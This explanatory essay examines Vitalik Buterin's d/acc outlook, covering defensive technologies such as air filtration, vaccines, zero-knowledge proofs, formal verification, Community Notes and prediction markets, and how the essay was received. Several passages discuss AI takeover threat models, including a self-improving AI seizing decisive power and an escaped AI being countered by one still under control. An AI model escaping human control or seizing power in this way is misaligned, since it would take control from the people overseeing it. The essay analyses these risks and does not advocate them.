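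Buterin doubts that people would trust anybody with this power, and in November 2023 he ran polls to find out. He asked respondents whether, if a technology were too dangerous to release to everyone, they would rather let a single group monopolise it or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran the polls on three platforms, with a corporation, a government or a multinational body as the monopolist. A majority chose delay in all nine cases, by at least two to one in seven of them.

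Each of the nine polls was small. Buterin relied on their agreement to make up for that, but they could agree because their samples shared the same bias. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want an alternative to state-run money, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising. One of the platforms was Warpcast, an app for a social network that runs partly on Ethereum. The question also left out the option e/acc's founders would have picked, letting everyone have the technology at once. The polls therefore show that people who already distrust authority would rather wait than give it a monopoly, but they show very little about the general public.

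They nonetheless led Buterin to wonder whether an outright ban on research into extremely advanced AI, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, might be more popular if governments also required the permitted models to be open source. Most regulatory proposals at the time would instead have licensed a limited number of developers. His suggestion fits poorly with his warnings about the harm of even a decade's delay, and shows that he feared a monopoly much more than delay.

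When Wiblin asked about this fear, the Russian-born Buterin said that it was not just an American libertarian quirk and that governments distrust each other as well. People might accept their own government running the world's AI, but few would accept a major government chosen at random.

The usual alternative is to have many AIs under many owners, so that none can dominate. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI", and it is close to what Verdon wanted. He likes the idea but thinks it is unstable, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. Its community has worked constantly to prevent any single program from running most of the network, and the share of the largest one, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45. Many other markets have ended in natural monopolies.

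With AI, a balance of power could be harder to maintain, depending on how capabilities grow. If two systems start with capabilities A and B and both grow exponentially at the same rate k, their capabilities after time t are A·e^(kt) and B·e^(kt). The ratio is still A/B, so the balance holds. But if AIs help to improve themselves, the growth rate may rise with capability. The leader would then grow proportionally faster, turning a small lead into a large one. If progress comes in sudden jumps, the first system to make a jump could take all the power. Buterin's objection depends on one of these last two patterns, which he considers likely enough to worry about, though he does not try to prove that either will occur. Nielsen agrees, arguing that information industries very often produce one or two big winners.

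### Merging with the machines

As a first step, Buterin proposed that developers build AI tools that keep a person involved throughout, instead of AI that works apart from people. A typical image generator in 2023 produced a picture from a single instruction. Buterin preferred an AI version of Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI revise each other's drafts. He also liked the Open Agency Architecture, which splits planning, acting and interpreting into separate parts with human feedback between them. He argued that involving people in every step reduces both the incentive to hand high-level planning to the AI and the chance that it does something nobody wanted.

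Buterin does not think that tools will be enough. He argues that unless a world government can stop every small group with a few graphics chips, somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than humans, and people using tools with their hands could not keep up with it. He therefore wants closer links between people and machines. Brain-computer interfaces would cut the time they take to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds, and biology might improve the brain directly. In the end people might upload their minds, run as software and protect themselves by keeping backups. Humans would then themselves have become superintelligent. He concedes that the later stages "get weird", and told Wiblin that he could be totally wrong about the route and that people should explore perhaps ten at once.

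Wiblin thought merging humans with AI was a false hope, because dangerous AI might be five or ten years away and good brain interfaces much further. He also doubted that the human part would be worth keeping, just as an engineer who wants to cross the Atlantic as fast as possible would not build an aeroplane around a bird. The pressure that makes companies and countries adopt AI would also make them drop the slow biological component. Only a ban on AI without a human component would prevent this, and that would take the kind of enforcement Buterin wants to avoid.

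Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, is not an easy task to specify. Much of human intelligence may have evolved for dealing with other people, and developers already train AI on text and video that humans made. This is a reasonable answer for the near future, but it does not address the longer run, as he more or less admitted. He brought up the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a world of uploaded minds, and the fear that competition there would favour less and less conscious minds. He said his first instinct in such a world might be to leave on a very fast spaceship. He had argued that competition would keep Star Trek's human captains from lasting, but he has no clear account of why merged humans would escape it.

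Nielsen worries about who would own the link between brains and computers. He thinks technology shifts control towards the people who make it, even when the code is open. He could rewrite his browser, for example, but in practice he uses the one he gets. Buterin wanted security-minded open-source developers to lead on brain interfaces because such devices could read and write people's thoughts, but few users would be able to inspect or alter their own devices.

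A more basic objection is that merging changes the people who hold human values instead of protecting those values as they are now. Somebody with a machine in their head, or somebody who has become a program, may not care about what people care about today, and nothing in Buterin's sequence of steps would preserve those concerns. A person who wanted to keep human values safe might start from the lives people lead and insist that any change should first do them no harm. Buterin acknowledges that the steps are irreversible but argues that independent superintelligences would make all these problems worse, which is persuasive only if either merging or independent superintelligence is bound to happen.

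Buterin and Wiblin also disagreed about how bad it would be to lose control to benevolent machines. Wiblin said he had enjoyed being a child and could imagine enjoying it again. Buterin argued that many people would rather act than have others look after them, citing people with tens of millions of dollars who keep working. Wiblin suspected that such people get disproportionate news coverage.

The proposal has a political advantage that does not depend on whether uploading works. A pause gives people time, and Buterin kept asking what they wanted it for. He thought AI safety's message to developers amounted to "you should just stop", while e/acc told them they were already heroes. He wanted to tell them to keep building, and to do so profitably, but to choose more carefully what they built. In a 2026 talk, *ai with us*, he was still arguing for AI that works with people, and he warned that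 a handful of models trained on the same data could make the world more uniform.

### An appeal to eight philosophies

Near the end, Buterin explains how d/acc fits eight existing outlooks. He tells e/acc supporters that it is a more selective subspecies of their movement, and effective altruists that it is a "re-branding" of differential technology development with more weight on liberal and democratic values. He presents it to libertarians as a version of their philosophy that accepts some government intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. He tells blockchain advocates that it gives their work a broader purpose than complaints about banks and inflation. He also addresses public health advocates, followers of the economist Glen Weyl, who want better tools for democratic cooperation, solarpunks, who, like him, favor collective action, and lunarpunks, who care most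 about privacy.

The description for e/acc readers is generous. Buterin shares their impatience with delay and their ambition to reach the stars, but he starts from the value of people, whereas Verdon starts from physics. Buterin calls humans "the brightest star" because they are the only things known to try, however imperfectly, to be good. The Sun, he notes, will one day make the Earth uninhabitable and is incapable of caring. Like Verdon, he can accept minds that run on computers, but he wants them to have begun as human minds.

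Wiblin suggested to Buterin that a cynic might attribute the essay's warm reception to its refusal to choose a side. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by changing what people build than by pushing only for faster or slower development. But he had seen how this could fail in the Ethereum community, where he said people often respond to his recommendations by describing what they were already doing as part of his vision, with "10% change of behaviour" and 90 percent new description.

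## The defensive technologies and how each is meant to work

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four groups, starting by separating the world of atoms from the world of bits. He divides atoms by scale, into large-scale physical defence and defence against microbes. He divides bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone would agree about someone who breaks into a computer, and he calls protection against hackers cyber defence. People disagree about what counts as misinformation or a scam, and he calls protection against those information defence. The distinction matters for decentralisation because software can stop a hacker by following fixed rules, while a tool against falsehood needs some way to judge what is false without letting one authority decide.

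### Local power and supplies

Buterin distrusts weapons programmes, even defensive ones. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he admired how cheaply Ukraine, which has no real navy, had destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But he warned that people who build weapons for one war may soon see them used in a very different one. He thinks resilient infrastructure is the most underrated physical defence. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so communities that could supply themselves would lose far fewer people.

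Buterin's model is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. He wants a "Starlink of electricity", in which each home or village has its own solar power, and something similar for food and perhaps vaccines. On an ordinary grid, an attacker who destroys one large power station or substation can black out a region. If thousands of buildings have panels and batteries, the attacker has to disable them one at a time. The batteries supply power at night, and the equipment must be able to disconnect from the grid and run alone, which many rooftop systems cannot do. Buterin adds that such tools are unlikely to be much use for attack.

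Owners of rooftop solar panels can generate electricity without anyone's permission, although they still depend on distant factories for replacements. Starlink is a poorer example of spreading control, because one company runs the satellites and can refuse service. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that the service works in a war, but it also shows a country relying on a single operator. Buterin argues for local electricity in general terms and gives no figures for how long a village could manage on its own.

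### Cleaning the air

Buterin gives much more detail about disease. He concentrates on airborne viruses, which he expects to be the most dangerous, and wants buildings to slow their spread before anyone notices an outbreak.

An infected person breathes out particles that drift around a room and accumulate. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter pulls the air through a dense mat of fibres that traps them. If the air mixes well, a particle stays in the room for an average of V/Q hours, where V is the room's volume and Q is the volume of clean air the filter delivers each hour. Buterin hopes to cut that time from about an hour to about a minute. Ultraviolet light inactivates microbes instead of trapping them. One form, far-UVC, has a wavelength of 222 nanometres and barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes. According to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered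 pandemics*, a 2025 review, this lets people run the lamps in occupied rooms without acute side effects.

Filtering does not have to stop every infection. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks once it is below. Suppose that each case of a new disease would normally infect 3 others and that filtering halves this to 1.5. Suppose also that 60 percent of people follow a protocol, such as wearing masks when there is virus about, that cuts their transmission by 70 percent. Transmission across the whole population then falls by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and

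R = 1.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.87.

A hundred cases would lead to 87 in the next round of infection, about 76 in the one after, and about 25 in the tenth. With filtering alone, R would be 1.5 and the tenth round would have nearly 6,000 cases. With the protocol alone, R would be 1.74. Together, the two measures stop an outbreak that neither would stop alone, even though 40 percent of people have done nothing.

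*d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) illustrates the same reasoning with a story set in 2042. After reports of a new virus, prediction markets give a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists have already sequenced the virus, and owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it from a single breath or from 15 minutes of indoor air. Open-source instructions for making a vaccine should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing yet, because their buildings already filter the air. Someone with an immune condition is more careful and uses an AI assistant, running on their own device, that recommends only the restaurants with the safest air. Two months later the disease is gone. About 60 percent of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home if they tested positive, which was enough to bring the reproduction number below 1. Simulations suggest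 that twenty years earlier the same disease could have been five times worse than Covid.

Buterin does not give a starting value for R, and the result depends heavily on it. His worst case on the podcast was a plague that kills 45 percent of its victims and starts with an R of 18. He guessed that filtering might bring this down to 9 or less. From 9, the protocol in the example would cut transmission by 42 percent, leaving R at about 5.2, but stopping the spread would take a cut of 89 percent. Clean air would slow a disease like that while a vaccine was developed, but the vaccine would still be needed.

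The example also needs effective filters. With a starting R of 3 and the same protocol, filtering has to reduce transmission by about 43 percent, and trials have not shown an effect that large. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned English care homes either to use portable HEPA filters in communal rooms and bedrooms or to carry on as usual. In the 91 homes that finished the trial, residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without. The adjusted rate was 8 percent lower with filters, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 36 percent lower to 33 percent higher. The comparison is rough because the trial counted infections and did not measure R, but even a 36 percent reduction falls short of 43 percent.

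However, the researchers ran the filters on low settings because of noise and cold draughts, which would put off people in other buildings too. On their quietest setting, the bedroom units delivered 60 cubic metres of clean air an hour. In a bedroom of 30 cubic metres, a particle would stay in the air for half an hour on average. Cutting that to Buterin's one minute would take 1,800 cubic metres an hour, thirty times as much. Filters also do little about infection at close range, and care home staff have to get close to residents.

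Results elsewhere are mixed. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, a 2025 analysis of a trial in 200 American classrooms, found no overall reduction in airborne virus with HEPA purifiers. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, a 2026 review, reports that filters strongly reduce particle concentrations and sometimes reduce illness. It cites a trial in 95 Italian classrooms where absences fell by 11 percent. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, a randomised trial from 2025, found no significant difference in its main comparison, though a model of the whole study period put infections 12.2 percent lower with ultraviolet light.

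*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial with a stricter design, which uses 848 ultraviolet units installed in 12 nursing homes. Some units have hidden filters that block the light, so nobody on site can tell which are working. Each home spends one winter with working units and one without, and the second winter period ended in April 2026.

On present evidence, cleaning the air at a strength people will tolerate may prevent some illness, but probably much less than it would have to for Buterin's argument to hold. It does suit his politics, because anyone who controls a building can install a filter, and the filter collects no information about the people inside and requires nothing of them.

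### Early warning and vaccines

Detecting an outbreak quickly matters because cases multiply. If each infected person infects three others on average (R = 3) and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to 3⁶ = 729 new cases in the sixth round, about a month later. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that good analysis of public sources might have revealed Covid about a month before people recognised it.

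Buterin wants two kinds of early warning for outbreaks. Laboratories can test sewage for genetic material from pathogens, which detects infections even in people who have not seen a doctor. Analysts can also search social media for sudden increases in posts from people who say they feel ill. A new virus is easier to detect in sewage if it resembles a known one, because laboratories already know which sequences to look for. Buterin wants the methods and data to be open, so that hobbyists and foreign institutions can run the same analysis and no government can hide an outbreak on its territory. Anyone can analyse public posts, but sewage monitoring still needs the cooperation of whoever runs the sewers.

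Buterin describes a vaccine pipeline in which scientists sequence the virus, software turns the sequence into a vaccine design, and local laboratories make the vaccine from published instructions. He objects that only two or three places could make some Covid vaccines, because these depended on complicated fatty particles to carry their active ingredient. He prefers simpler vaccines that people could spray into their own noses without trained staff. The first Covid vaccines reduced symptoms but did much less to stop people from passing on the virus. Nasal vaccines might block transmission better because the coronavirus enters through the nose.

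His timetable ranges from a few days, on the podcast, to weeks, in the 2042 story. A design can be ready that quickly, but someone still has to test whether it is safe and effective, and he does not explain how testing would fit into that time. In *d/acc: one year later* he reported progress on open-source vaccines whose contents outsiders can verify, but conceded that the leading vaccine projects were still proprietary. The village "bio printer" he imagines would distribute power more widely than almost anything else in his programme, but it could also make the risks of biotechnology more widespread.

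### Proof without disclosure

Website operators have good reason to check that visitors are real people and not automated accounts. The usual checks make people identify themselves or solve puzzles, and they cause the most trouble for people who use privacy software or live in countries the operators distrust. Buterin proposes zero-knowledge proofs instead, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

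A standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who thinks the balls are identical. The friend puts them behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly, while someone who is bluffing has a one-in-two chance each time and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but never learns which is red.

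The versions used online, known as ZK-SNARKs, replace the questions with a single short proof that anyone can check by computer. A modern passport, for example, contains a chip with the holder's details and a digital signature from the government that issued it. Normally a website would have to see the details to check the signature. With a ZK-SNARK, the holder's phone checks the signature and produces a proof that it did so correctly. The website learns that the visitor is a citizen of a given country, but not who they are. The program can also generate an identifier that is always the same for the same passport but cannot be traced to its owner, so a website can limit each person to one vote or one account.

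In 2023, thousands of people used the Zupass application to prove that they held tickets for Devconnect, an Ethereum conference. In January 2025, Buterin reported that ZK-SNARKs were also being used in government identity systems and social media. These uses show that the technique works in practice, but not how much fraud it prevents.

Although the checking needs no central operator, it relies on passports issued by governments. A government could sign a million passports for fake citizens, and a person whom no state recognises cannot take part. Buterin therefore suggests accepting other credentials, such as cryptocurrency holdings, although that favours people with money. People can also sell their identities. Buterin gave 80,000 Hours the example of someone paying Ghanaian villagers $35 each for identities based on eye scans. He expects that no proof of personhood will ever be perfect.

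### Proof that code is correct

Attackers usually get into computers through mistakes in software. Programmers test for these mistakes, but a test covers only the cases somebody thought to try. In formal verification, they write down a property the program must have and prove mathematically that it holds for every possible input. A small separate program then checks each step of the proof.

A programmer might want to prove that a program for transferring money between accounts never creates or destroys any. If it moves an amount x from an account holding a to another holding b, the accounts end up with a − x and b + x, which still add up to a + b. But if the program reads both balances before it changes either, a customer can create money by transferring x from an account to itself, because the program writes a − x and then overwrites it with a + x. Even a thousand tests with two different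 accounts would miss this error, but the proof would fail until the programmer dealt with the case.

Verification guarantees only the properties that somebody wrote down. If the programmer forgets to require that only the owner can move the money, a verified program may still let a thief move it. The other obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs, but by late 2026 AI had begun writing them for existing software libraries. Buterin expects AI to help defenders here, because if everyone has an excellent bug finder, developers can run it before they publish and leave attackers nothing to exploit. Whether defence wins overall depends on how quickly people repair the software they already use.

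Formal verification spreads power in a modest but useful way, because anyone with the code and the proof can run the checker instead of trusting the program's author or a company that certifies it. This is directly relevant to Ethereum, where a mistake in code that controls cryptocurrency can let a thief take all of it.

### Community Notes

Buterin's favourite example of information defence is Community Notes, which adds corrections and context to posts on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write the notes, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm selects which ones everybody sees. Until 28 February 2022, a note appeared if at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful, so a large group on one political side could get notes shown that its opponents rejected. The platform then switched to an algorithm that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

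Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core of it. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average rating across the whole system, iᵤ is how generous the user tends to be, fᵤ is the user's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's slant. The algorithm infers viewpoint and slant from who rated what, without anyone labeling users or notes as left or right. When a user and a note lean the same way, fᵤ × fₙ is positive and raises the predicted rating, and when they lean in opposite ways, it is negative and lowers it. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for slant. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values, and a note appears only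 if its iₙ is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

For example, suppose there is no penalty, μ + iᵤ is 0.5 for everyone, and each user's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 call a note helpful, and ten at −1 call it unhelpful. An iₙ of 0 and an fₙ of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The note has 90 percent approval but a helpfulness score of 0, so it stays hidden, although the old rule would have displayed it. If both groups call a note helpful, its fₙ is 0 and its iₙ is 0.5, so it appears.

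Notes with a political point can still pass. Buterin's example is a note on a post by the novelist Stephen King, who wrote that Covid was killing more than 1,000 people a day. The note corrected this to more than 1,000 a month. The correction suited one side of the argument about Covid, but people on both sides could accept it.

Posts get far fewer reposts and likes after a note appears on them. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which volunteers had proposed notes. They used a weighted average of similar posts whose notes never appeared to estimate how each noted post would have done without its note. After the note appeared, posts gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts and 44.1 percent fewer likes than estimated. Over their whole lives, they had only 11.6 percent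 fewer reposts, which implies that about three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

The main weaknesses of notes are delay and low coverage. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite research showing that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, and that only about 13 percent of posts with a proposed note ever display one. This is partly because notes need agreement from raters with different viewpoints, which many never get. Selvam and colleagues, who have deployed countermeasures at X, say coordinated raters could also fake this agreement.

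The rule may also have changed how volunteers behave. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the switch and found that raters divided less neatly into two camps afterward, although a larger share of their interactions was negative. Independent judges scored the later notes higher on average, but the sample was only 160 notes and the difference was not statistically significant. Other things also changed at X in those months, so the rule may not have caused these differences.

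Since September 2025, X has let outsiders connect AI programs that write Community Notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a three-month trial of one such program, which compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored significantly higher. They were also more widely accepted across political viewpoints. X's own staff report that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86 percent since AI writers arrived (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026).

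This has made it harder to claim that Community Notes spreads power. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes that the public saw, though it has to follow the same rules as outside programs, and human raters still decide what appears. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the results and catch manipulation. No editor decides what is true, but X still runs the servers, sets the threshold and could end the programme. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems, so no single company controls the method.

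### Prediction markets

Buterin likes prediction markets partly because Community Notes is slow. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 62 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 75 percent chance, buying one brings an expected profit of 13 cents. Buying pushes the price up, and selling by people who think the chance is lower pushes it down. The price at which the two sides balance can be read as a rough probability. Traders with relevant information have a reason to act at once, and those who are confident and wrong lose money.

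Researchers test whether prediction-market prices behave like probabilities by checking whether events priced at 70 cents happen about 70 percent of the time. Le (2026) did this in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Sports prices were close to correct in the last two days before an event. Political prices stayed too near 50 percent, so a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the result corresponded to a probability of about 83 percent. Short-term weather prices were too far from 50 percent. A price is therefore useful evidence, but its meaning depends on the subject and the time left.

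The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a prominent test of prediction markets. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that the markets correctly favoured a Democratic victory but misjudged some races, including one in South Carolina. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that for most of the campaign they did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. They did better near election day, when polls and forecasts were out of date. This fits Buterin's view that markets are most useful for absorbing news quickly.

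His 2042 story relies on a prediction market about a local outbreak, which would probably attract few traders. He admits that low volume is a serious flaw in all but the most prominent markets, and suggests letting AIs trade in the rest. He has also proposed speeding up Community Notes by borrowing an idea from prediction markets and giving more weight to raters whose early votes match the consensus two days later.

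Prediction markets give anyone with money influence in proportion to it. On Kalshi, Le found that 0.15 percent of trades accounted for about 15 percent of the contracts traded. Kalshi is a conventional exchange overseen by an American regulator. Polymarket lets people trade under pseudonyms and runs on a blockchain, so it relies less on a central operator, but someone still has to decide what happened before contracts can pay out.

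### Survive and thrive

Buterin came to think that his 2023 essay explained how people might protect themselves but said too little about what they should do with their safety, and that his hopes for better collective decisions and for merging with AI seemed unrelated to the rest. In *d/acc: one year later*, he extended his chart of technologies with an axis running from "survive" to "thrive", and argued that the two ends are closely connected in every domain.

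Solar panels and batteries keep a village running when the grid fails and support clean economic growth in ordinary times. Zero-knowledge proofs protect people from surveillance and let researchers use data that patients would otherwise refuse to share. Community Notes is meant for places where people try to deceive each other, while Pol.is applies a similar method among people willing to cooperate. In medicine, Buterin points to research on viruses that persist in the body after an infection. This research may explain long Covid, and he speculates that it could also help with Alzheimer's disease and ageing.

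The axis makes d/acc easier to fund. People rarely spend much on protection from a disaster they have never seen, but they will buy a battery that lowers their bills, and it protects them too. The axis does not make technologies easier to classify, because being useful in normal times doesn't show that a technology is safe in a crisis. Buterin welcomes cheap, accessible biotechnology for health and longer life, but in 2023 he warned that the same progress was making it easier to create deadly viruses.

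## How accelerationists and AI safety researchers received the essay, 2023–2024

*My techno-optimism* won praise from people who had been attacking each other for months. Wiblin told Buterin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it might be the only thing ever shared approvingly by both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns that AI could kill everyone. Andreessen had put "existential risk" on his list of enemies in October 2023. Eight days before Buterin published the essay, Lichtenberg (2023) described Andreessen's tweets about the turmoil at OpenAI as the equivalent of "I told you so".

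Andreessen's sharing of the essay does not show which parts of it he accepted, and he also linked to Nielsen's more critical notes. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended the essay, but accelerationists published few arguments about it. No reply by Verdon from 2023 or 2024 has been found, though he later debated Buterin in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Most of the detailed responses came from people who were worried about AI or belonged to neither camp.

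On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, habryka (2023), in *My techno-optimism [By Vitalik Buterin]*, linked to the essay on the day it appeared. Readers' votes gave the link 107 points, the second-highest score of that day's posts. He agreed with a lot of the essay but had mixed feelings about attempts to found social movements and ideologies. Nielsen was also wary of the label. He wrote that the visions that survive have good names, but they tend to attract tribes, and "tribe is often the enemy of good thought". He still liked the essay because it did not try to explain everything with one principle, a habit he disliked in both Marxism-Leninism and e/acc.

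Much of the praise was for Buterin's manner. Roberts admired his empathy and lack of ego, and contrasted him with Andreessen and the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who Roberts thought had contempt for people who disagreed with them. Wiblin thought readers in every camp could tell that Buterin liked and respected them, and admitted that he would be less open to an essay that began by explaining why 80,000 Hours is rubbish. Buterin said he had deliberately presented a middle path. He often criticises categories instead of named people, to give those people a chance to improve. He said the drawback of being a kind of diplomat was feeling "ideologically homeless".

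Buterin's standing also helped. One LessWrong reader pointed out that Bostrom had made similar arguments years earlier without reconciling anyone. But Buterin was a famous technologist with millions of followers, and accelerationists already respected him.

### Three summaries of one essay

Another LessWrong reader doubted that people could unite behind 10,000 words of what looked like a random assortment of beliefs. To test whether others had found the same idea in d/acc, the reader asked them to summarise it in a paragraph before reading each other's summaries. Three short accounts of the essay, all from the first two weeks, approximate that test.

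*AISN #27*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which released the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, presents d/acc as a way to protect society from catastrophe without handing control of AI to governments. It emphasises Buterin's view that AI, unlike most technologies, threatens humanity's existence.

In the cryptocurrency publication Unchained, David Z. Morris was glad that Buterin had given "short shrift" to "sci-fi fantasies of destructive AI", and thought Buterin was far more concerned about humans becoming pets. Morris called d/acc a rebranding of the Ethereum community's left-wing libertarianism and placed it closer to e/acc than to effective altruism. Roberts's account covers Buterin's caution about AI and his distrust of small groups of decision-makers, but omits defence.

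Morris was wrong about the essay's treatment of extinction, which has its own section, "Existential risk is a big deal". He also misread Buterin's call for "a security-focused open-source movement", which was about brain-computer interfaces, as a criticism of effective altruists who were reluctant to share AI models.

In all three accounts, Buterin welcomed technology in general, saw a danger in AI and did not want a small group to control it. But the accounts differ on what the defences are for, which a developer would need to know when choosing what to build.

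### Why both camps could accept it

Wiblin put many of the objections to Buterin in person, in an interview of almost three hours. They recorded it in London about a week before Ethereum's Dencun upgrade. Entrepreneur First had opened its def/acc programme by the time 80,000 Hours released the interview, and the company extended the application deadline for listeners.

Wiblin asked why people who were very sceptical of the case for AI risk had welcomed an essay that argued for it. Buterin replied that he had taken both extinction and tyranny seriously. He said many other people's biggest fear was that AI would create a totalitarian world government, "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape".

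Wiblin had much the same theory. He said people who seemed to be arguing about whether rogue AI was a serious technical risk may really have been arguing about authority. Those who most feared central power hated any proposal to control computing, while others, including Wiblin, thought such control might be acceptable for the sake of safety. He traced his own trust in authority to growing up in Australia with a fairly benevolent government, kind parents and a good school. He thought that if everyone accepted that rogue AI and central power were both dangerous, and disagreed only about which was worse, they had more in common than they realised.

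The two camps had also been friends until recently. Buterin recalled that effective altruists and the sort of people who later joined e/acc were on the same side around 2020, when The New York Times was in a dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander over publishing his real name. Wiblin was dismayed that a host of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless had since described effective altruism as anti-technology. Nielsen went further and classed effective altruism, e/acc and d/acc together as forms of "technocratic capitalism", in which, he argued, a small number of people make technology and impose it on everyone else. On this view, Buterin had reconciled two groups that were already close.

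Buterin insisted that people who agree about the dangers can still disagree about the remedy. Wiblin suggested that the quarrel was narrow, because everybody wanted the same technologies eventually and differed only about whether the order mattered. Buterin argued that it could be much deeper. An AI just below the dangerous level could earn its maker trillions of dollars, so stopping people from going further would take something like a global government. Once that power existed, he said, others would try to seize it for their own purposes. They might ban the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, a technology Buterin supports. Wiblin answered that everyone in this debate would at least see such a ban as an undesirable side effect, which is probably true but would not prevent the ban.

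Wiblin and Buterin both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10 percent, which Wiblin called almost the most inconvenient figure possible. He said he would want to go ahead quickly for the benefits if the chance were one in a thousand, and that it would be crazy to continue if it were one in two, but at 10 percent he did not know whether slowing down was worth it. Buterin compared this to Covid, which he thought was so divisive because it was only moderately deadly. If it had killed 45 percent of those infected, he said, everyone would have agreed to close everything down.

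### When the first failure is fatal

A LessWrong reader objected that Buterin's environmental examples, such as smog and damage to the ozone layer, had existed for years before people dealt with them, whereas there may be only one attempt with superintelligence.

Another reader replied that this depends on how an AI's abilities grow with its computing power. Suppose they grow logarithmically:

ability = k × log₁₀(computing power).

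One reader argued that if each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, k, to an AI's ability, a system with a thousand times as much computing power as another is ahead by only 3k. If a new AI escaped, people could use the last one they controlled against it. Theirs would be somewhat less able, but they would have most of the world's computers and weapons. The reader conceded that diminishing returns were a finding about existing algorithms, and that a different algorithm might not have them.

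Even if the formula is right, it does not measure how much harm an extra 3k of ability could do. That extra ability might make it possible to design a lethal virus, and most of the world's computers would be little help once the virus was spreading. The reply also assumes that people would notice the escape in time.

In an update the day after he published his notes, Nielsen raised a version of the objection that does not depend on superintelligence. He argued that people have survived dangerous technologies because worse threats provoke stronger responses, and he approved of d/acc as a way to strengthen this feedback. But there may also be what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. He found d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he considered it a good start that leaves out the main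 long-term problem of how to avoid discovering them. He thought ignorance was probably the only sensible way to govern such recipes.

This exposes a gap in d/acc. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis rests on the same possibility, which led him to the kind of surveillance Buterin wanted to avoid. Keeping the world ignorant would be just as hard to reconcile with d/acc, because somebody would have to decide which research to forbid and watch the people who might do it anyway. Buterin could reasonably answer that nobody knows whether such recipes exist, whereas there have been many tyrannies. But the air filters and early warnings he proposes would help against only some recipes, and he has no general way to tell which.

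Merging with AI does not escape the objection, because a serious mistake in an irreversible step might not allow a second attempt either.

### Protecting people from persuasion

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and computer scientist, liked Buterin's framing but feared that AI would by its nature help attackers. Wiblin put one of his arguments to Buterin on 80,000 Hours. AI is likely to speed up research in many directions at once, and a single direction that favours attack could be enough to destabilise the world or cause human extinction. Suppose there are 50 such directions, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of giving attackers an advantage that nobody can counter. The chance that at least one of them does is

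1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Buterin replied that defence in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, but he was not sure that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. In the example, this would make advantages that nobody can counter much rarer than 2 percent. At 0.1 percent each, the total falls to about 5 percent. He was less confident about the transition, because sudden jumps in technology tempt people to give up on diplomacy and try their luck. He added that progress in one defence can remove dangers elsewhere. Fixing computer security, for instance, would rule out every catastrophe that depends on an AI hacking into computer systems.

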